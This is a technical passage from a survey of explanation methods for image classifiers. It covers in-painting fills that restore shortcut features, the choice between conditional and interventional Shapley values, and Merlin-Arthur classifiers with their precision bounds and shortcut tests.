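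A classifier can give the same output for the original and filled images for different reasons. It might recognise a goose by its beak in the original photograph and by feathers that the in-painter added in the filled one. The distortion would be low, but the kept pixels would not be the reason for the original prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing the network's internal activity on a filled image with its activity on the original. It also checks whether evidence for the label appears when the input is completely black. RDE's distortion measures only changes in the output, though one could add a term for internal activity.

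Synthetic images allow a more direct check. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced artificial birds whose parts can be removed individually. A researcher can render the same bird without its beak instead of filling the region with a guess at what was behind it. The dataset is newer than FIDO and Agarwal and Nguyen's methods, but one could use it to run the same RDE search with noise, blur and an in-painter, and check each mask against images in which the unkept parts are really absent. The classifier would need training on birds with missing parts, since otherwise these images would also be outside its training distribution.

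## When the in-painter restores what the model relied on

Suppose nearly every photograph of a ship in a dataset also shows water, and a classifier has learned to output "ship" whenever it detects water. A correct explanation would mark the water. But when a mask keeps only the ship, an in-painter trained on the same photographs paints water around it. The classifier still outputs "ship", the distortion is low, and the ship alone is accepted as the explanation. Anyone checking the classifier would conclude that it works as intended.

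Wäldchen and colleagues raise this objection in the Merlin-Arthur paper against the in-painting methods of Chang and colleagues and of Agarwal and Nguyen. Their other example is a set of horse photographs that carry an image source tag. If the in-painter adds the tag whenever it receives a horse, a classifier that detects only the tag will seem to recognise horses. The paper illustrates the problem with a drawing rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. However, the near-zero importance measured for "hot" in "hot air balloons" is an example of the same mechanism.

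The objection is serious because one correlation causes both errors. Detecting water works as a shortcut only if nearly all ships are on water, and in that case the in-painter nearly always restores the water.

### The example in numbers

Let $x_1 = 1$ if a picture contains a ship and $x_2 = 1$ if it contains water, and suppose that half of all pictures contain a ship and half contain water. The classifier outputs $x_2$, and the input is (1, 1). Given a ship, the in-painter draws water with probability 0.95. With an empty mask, which keeps neither feature, it draws water with probability 0.5. The alternative to in-painting is to set each missing feature to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

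| Kept set | Distortion with the in-painter | Distortion with coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ship | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| water | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

When only the ship is kept, the in-painter leaves out the water 5% of the time, and the distortion is half that, or 0.025. The ship alone is therefore a valid explanation at a tolerance of 0.03 with the in-painter, but not with coin flips. The water alone is valid with either fill.

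A search for the lowest distortion at a fixed size would still select the water, because 0 is less than 0.025. On a real photograph, the two sets differ in size. Suppose the in-painter needs 300 pixels of the ship to paint water around it, while the classifier needs 500 pixels of water. Keeping the ship then takes 200 fewer pixels, and a search with a penalty of $\lambda$ per pixel selects the ship whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.000125.

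The distortion of 0.025 is also half of the classifier's 5% error rate on ships. This relation holds for any strength of correlation, as long as the in-painter is accurate. If a share $r$ of ships are on water, the classifier misses $1-r$ of them, and keeping only the ship gives a distortion of $(1-r)/2$. The distortion therefore falls as the shortcut works better on the data, which makes the shortcut harder to find. At a tolerance of 0.03, the ship passes as the explanation for any water detector that gets at least 94% of ships right.

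A deletion search has a similar problem. Removing the water lowers the average score only to 0.95, because the in-painter usually puts the water back. To lower the score to 0.5, the search has to remove the ship too, even though the classifier ignores ships.

### A perfect in-painter doesn't help

If 95% of the ships in the data really are on water, the problem in the example comes from the conditional distribution itself, not from an error in the in-painter.

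In the earlier example with geese and water, four classifiers agreed on all the data but had different explanations with coin-flip fills. With exact conditional fills, all four have the same explanation, which is either feature alone. Keeping one feature brings back the other, so the classifiers never receive the inputs on which they differ. More generally, exact conditional fills produce only inputs that can occur in the data, so they can't distinguish two classifiers that agree there. This property would stop a dishonest owner from using a detector for filled inputs to hide a model's behaviour. It also makes a ship detector and a water detector look alike when ships and water always occur together.

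*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) considers an optimal classifier, whose score equals the true probability of the label given the whole input. It derives that the classifier's average score over all plausible completions equals the true probability of the label given only the kept part. This average measures how well the kept part predicts the label in the data and no longer depends on how the classifier works.

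They checked this on a survey of drug use, with ten yes-or-no features that predict whether a person has taken LSD. They explained one random forest with conditional fills. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The two sets of values agreed, even though the second was measured without using the forest being explained.

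For an imperfect classifier, filling in the missing pixels from their exact conditional distribution measures how well the kept part predicts the classifier's output on data like the training data. The ship does predict the water detector's output, so the in-painted explanation is correct in that sense. It is misleading only if readers take it to show which pixels the classifier's calculation depends on.

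### The case for breaking correlations

Researchers who use Shapley values disagree about the same choice, because the formula needs a score $u(S)$ for inputs in which only the features in $S$ are present. The two main candidates are

$$u_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \quad\text{and}\quad u_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here $X$ is a random input from the data and $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$. The conditional version fills in $\bar S$ with values drawn given the features in $S$, while the interventional version takes the values from a random input, independently of the features in $S$. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the two versions coincide when the features are independent, but the pixels of a photograph are not independent.

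For the water detector, they give these Shapley values:

| | Ship | Water |
|---|---|---|
| conditional | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| interventional | 0 | 0.5 |

A proper ship detector would have the same conditional values with the columns swapped, so a difference of only 0.05 separates a good classifier from a bad one.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the interventional version. In its example, two features are always equal and the model outputs one of them, yet conditional fills give the unused feature a nonzero Shapley value. This is consistent with the axiom that an irrelevant feature gets no credit, because the axiom applies to the score $u$, not to the model $\Phi$. In the ship example, $u_{\text{cond}}$ rises from 0.5 to 0.95 when the ship is added to the empty set, although $\Phi$ ignores ships.

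Their main argument is causal. They distinguish an object's features in the world from the numbers that enter the program. Ships and water tend to occur together in the world, but a user can enter any combination of numbers, and only these numbers cause the program's output. To find out what one input does, we should set it to its value and leave the others as they would have been. Entering a ship into the program doesn't change the entry for water, even though observing a ship makes water more likely. This reasoning leads to $u_{\text{int}}$ and requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the program.

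Lundberg and Lee defined their values with conditional fills and used independent fills as an approximation because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right definition and think it is a mistake to try to improve on it.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which setting one feature may change others that it causes. If a common cause, such as a photographer's visit to a harbour, explains the correlation, the result is the same as with interventional fills, and the ship gets no credit. An in-painter that followed this approach would need information about which correlations are causal, which a collection of photographs doesn't contain.

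### The case for staying close to the data

Frye and colleagues argue that interventional fills hide a different problem. They trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex is switched. The new network was as accurate as the old one and agreed with it on over 98.5% of the records. The interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values stayed similar to the old network's.

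Both results are accurate. The new network no longer reacts to the entry for sex, but the other entries carry much of the same information, so its decisions about men and women hardly changed. Someone checking for discrimination wants to know that this information still affects the outcome, and only the conditional values show it. In the ship example, the water is likewise a proxy for the ship, but the auditor needs to identify the proxy rather than the information it carries.

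Frye and colleagues also object that interventional fills depend on how a model behaves on inputs it wasn't trained for. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features, 99% of which were normal. In a normal point, all features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1, while in an outlier the first five are readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two kinds perfectly, so the five highest Shapley values for an outlier should have belonged to its first five features. With interventional fills, they didn't in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional fills failed far less often.

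Combining part of one point with part of another often mixes readings of 0 and 1, so the fill creates outliers. The same happens when a mask combines a ship with a patch of motorway. However, the experiment judges explanations by how the data was generated. That is the right standard for explaining why a point is unusual, but the detector may have classified the point on a different basis.

One method that Frye and colleagues propose needs no in-painter, and instead trains a second network to predict the original model's output from an input with missing features. The best possible prediction is $u_{\text{cond}}$. On MNIST, the mean squared error of this prediction was 0.0121, compared with 0.0257 for a generative model and 0.0448 for combining random digits. An RDE search could use the same method if the second network also predicted the square of the output. But this wouldn't answer the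 ship objection, because the network would learn that a ship predicts a high score.

### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither kind of fill is right in general. The paper illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is not an input, so its interventional value is zero, but its conditional value is nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. Including it in the conditional explanation lowers the values of the other features.

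Their case for interventional fills is a bank's loan model. An applicant who has been refused wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the model doesn't use won't help. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, starting from the top. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain to happen, since for a linear model the interventional value of feature $i$ is

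$$\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. Setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly this amount. The test therefore confirms a property of the formula.

Their example in favor of conditional fills is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random, and simulated a response that depended only on those 40. They then trained a linear model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gives credit to genes that the model left out. But a different training penalty, which spreads the weights across correlated genes, had a similar effect with interventional values. That approach took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

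Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations should be true to the model in most uses, where the goal is to explain the model itself. By this standard, a search for shortcuts should use interventional fills. But all their models are linear, and a linear model responds to a feature in the same way whatever the other features are, so it has no regions where its behaviour becomes erratic. An image classifier does have such regions. If it labels a ship surrounded by pieces of other photographs "jigsaw puzzle", we learn little about whether it needs water to recognise a ship. An auditor needs a realistic image of a ship on dry land, which neither method usually provides, because interventional fills rarely look realistic and conditional fills tend to restore the water.

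The choice also affects how people should test a method. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) built five artificial datasets of moving joints for which they could compute both kinds of Shapley value. They measured a method's error as one minus the correlation with the correct values. On one dataset, filling with zeros, the average in this data, had an error of 0.00 against the interventional values and 0.25 against the conditional ones. Earlier benchmarks compared every method with the conditional values, so they would have counted this difference as a fault.

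Two of Papillon and colleagues' datasets imitate walking, a repeating movement. Each stretch of time contains the same information, so conditional fills can restore any stretch from the others, and all get roughly equal credit. This is the ship problem with several interchangeable features. Papillon and colleagues call explanations by time meaningless for such data. On one of these datasets, dividing the sequence by joint instead of by time lowered the error of a variational autoencoder from 0.87 to 0.22.

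Papillon and colleagues' guide for practitioners recommends a generative model if it can reconstruct hidden features well, and interventional fills otherwise. But an in-painter that always restores the water around a ship would easily pass this check. The guide works for someone who already wants conditional values, and Papillon and colleagues do say that practitioners should state the intended target first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise recommends that every paper on Shapley values name the version it computes. Users may also find some versions easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws every missing feature independently, although it produces the least realistic inputs.

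### Comparing explanations under different fills

The simplest remedy is to compute the distortion of the same mask with both kinds of fill. In the ship example, the tenfold difference between 0.025 and 0.25 is a clear warning. On photographs, a large difference would be a less specific warning, because noise or spliced images raise the distortion of most masks, including those that mark the right pixels.

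Looking at individual completions is more informative than comparing averages. If 5% of the completions show a ship without water, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The water detector's score is 0 for these and 1 for the rest, so sorting by score would put the ships on land first. They are hard to see in an average and fall within a tolerance of 0.03. The method requires an in-painter that produces varied fills, which some, such as LaMa, don't. It also fails if the training data contains no ships on land, however many samples one draws.

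With a suitable prompt, Stable Diffusion could surround the kept ship with a dry dock instead of water. If the score collapses, the ship is not sufficient. But someone has to suspect first that the model relies on the water, and much of the reason for using an explanation method is to discover such dependencies.

### Training the in-painter on broader data

Wäldchen and colleagues blame the training data that the classifier and the in-painter share. This suggests training the in-painter on a wider collection. If only 60% of the ships in that collection were on water, keeping only the ship would have a distortion of 0.2, and the search would reject it.

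How well this works depends on where the correlation comes from. The source tag on the horse photographs is an accident of one collection, so an in-painter trained on other pictures of horses would be unlikely to add it. Ships, however, are on water most of the time. At a tolerance of 0.03, more than 6% of the ships in the broader data would have to be away from water, and that may not be true of a larger collection of ordinary photographs.

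A broader in-painter also conflicts with the original reason for in-painting, which is to keep the filled inputs in-distribution. A ship in a dry dock is realistic, but a classifier that has never received such a picture may respond to it unpredictably. Wäldchen and colleagues do not test a broader in-painter and propose to avoid modelling the data altogether.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

A Merlin-Arthur classifier trains three components together. Arthur is a classifier that receives only a small part of each input and can answer "don't know". Merlin and Morgana are feature selectors that choose this part. Merlin tries to get Arthur to give the correct label, while Morgana tries to get a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them made the selection.

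Morgana is there to prevent Merlin and Arthur from using a code, such as the earlier one in which Merlin selects the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. If Arthur learns this code, Morgana can select the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then succeed only by selecting something that occurs with only one label.

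Two quantities, measured on test data, show how well this has worked. Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur labels correctly from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share for which Morgana fails to get a wrong label. Let $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ be the corresponding failure rates, each for the worse of two labels. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound the precision of Merlin's selections. This is the probability that another input containing the selected feature has the same label, averaged over inputs:

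$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

$B$ is the ratio of the more common label to the rarer one. $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success in finding misleading features with Merlin's success in using the same features, since high soundness means little if Morgana searches badly. With $\epsilon_c = 0.05$, $\epsilon_s = 0.02$ and the other three numbers equal to 1, the precision is at least 0.93. If the two labels are equally common, the selected features carry at least 0.63 of the possible 1 bit of information about the label.

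The asymmetric feature correlation, $\kappa$, accounts for datasets in which a code still works against Morgana even though its features are uninformative. Suppose one label has six pictures with a different fruit in each and a seventh with six fish. The other label has six pictures with a different one of these fish in each and a seventh with all six fruits. Arthur can answer with the first label for any fruit and the second for any fish. This fails only for the seventh pictures, so both failure rates are 1/7. Yet each fruit appears once under each label, so the precision is only 0.5. Here $\kappa$ is 6, which gives a valid lower bound of 0.36. Wrongly setting $\kappa$ to 1 would give 0.71, which is above the actual precision.

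Nobody can calculate $\kappa$ for a complex dataset. It is at most the number of possible features in one input, but this bound grows as $2^d$ for arbitrary sets of pixels. If $\kappa$ were 100 in the calculation above, the guaranteed precision would drop from 0.93 to 0.27. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ and $1/\alpha$ are small, and argue that even if a dataset allows such a code, Merlin would have difficulty finding it.

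They tested the assumption on pairs of MNIST digits, where a small group of pixels recurs often enough to measure precision directly. One feature from a 4, for instance, appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large masks and much too low for very small ones.

They also tried to make the system hide discrimination. They trained it on census records to accept only men, let Merlin select one feature per person, and added a penalty for selecting the sex feature. Without Morgana, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur decoded the person's sex from the choice. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin selected the sex feature again. A higher penalty prevented this, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the system no longer discriminated.

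The records in this test left out marital status and relationship. When these entries were present, Merlin could use them to convey sex, because they correlate with it. The bound guarantees that a feature is informative, and water is informative about ships. A Merlin-Arthur classifier trained on the ship photographs could therefore detect water and still have high completeness and soundness. The advantage is that a person can notice the water in the mask. No in-painter restores it, so if Arthur depends on water and Merlin selects only the ship, Arthur can't reliably give the right answer. Merlin therefore has to select the water.

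The method requires a new classifier, so it can't explain one that already exists, and it has been hard to scale. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) compares the pixel version with an ordinary network and with its own version, in which Merlin selects 32 concepts instead of pixels, from a fixed vocabulary of words. The model CLIP measures how strongly each concept matches the image.

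| Accuracy or completeness | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on complete images | 81.5% | 76.0% |
| Merlin-Arthur on pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 83.3% | 67.0% |

The pixel version was still at least 96% sound on both datasets, which is easy to achieve when "don't know" counts as a success. The concept version is far more accurate, but its explanations depend on CLIP. If CLIP detects "ship" partly from the water, selecting that concept hides the shortcut again. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits CLIP's biases to some extent and that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't generally be estimated from data. They use the theory as motivation and don't calculate the bound.

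A direct test of shortcuts used artificial scenes with three labels, where an irrelevant property such as a grey cube gave away the label during training. When every training image contained the shortcut, the method's accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower on images without it, compared with 3.7 points for an ordinary nonlinear classifier on the same concepts. When 105 of the training images (1%) lacked the shortcut, the gap fell to 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary classifier. The method had the smaller gap only when some training images broke the correlation. Someone with 105 photographs of ships on dry land can also run an existing classifier on them and count its errors, without any explanation method.
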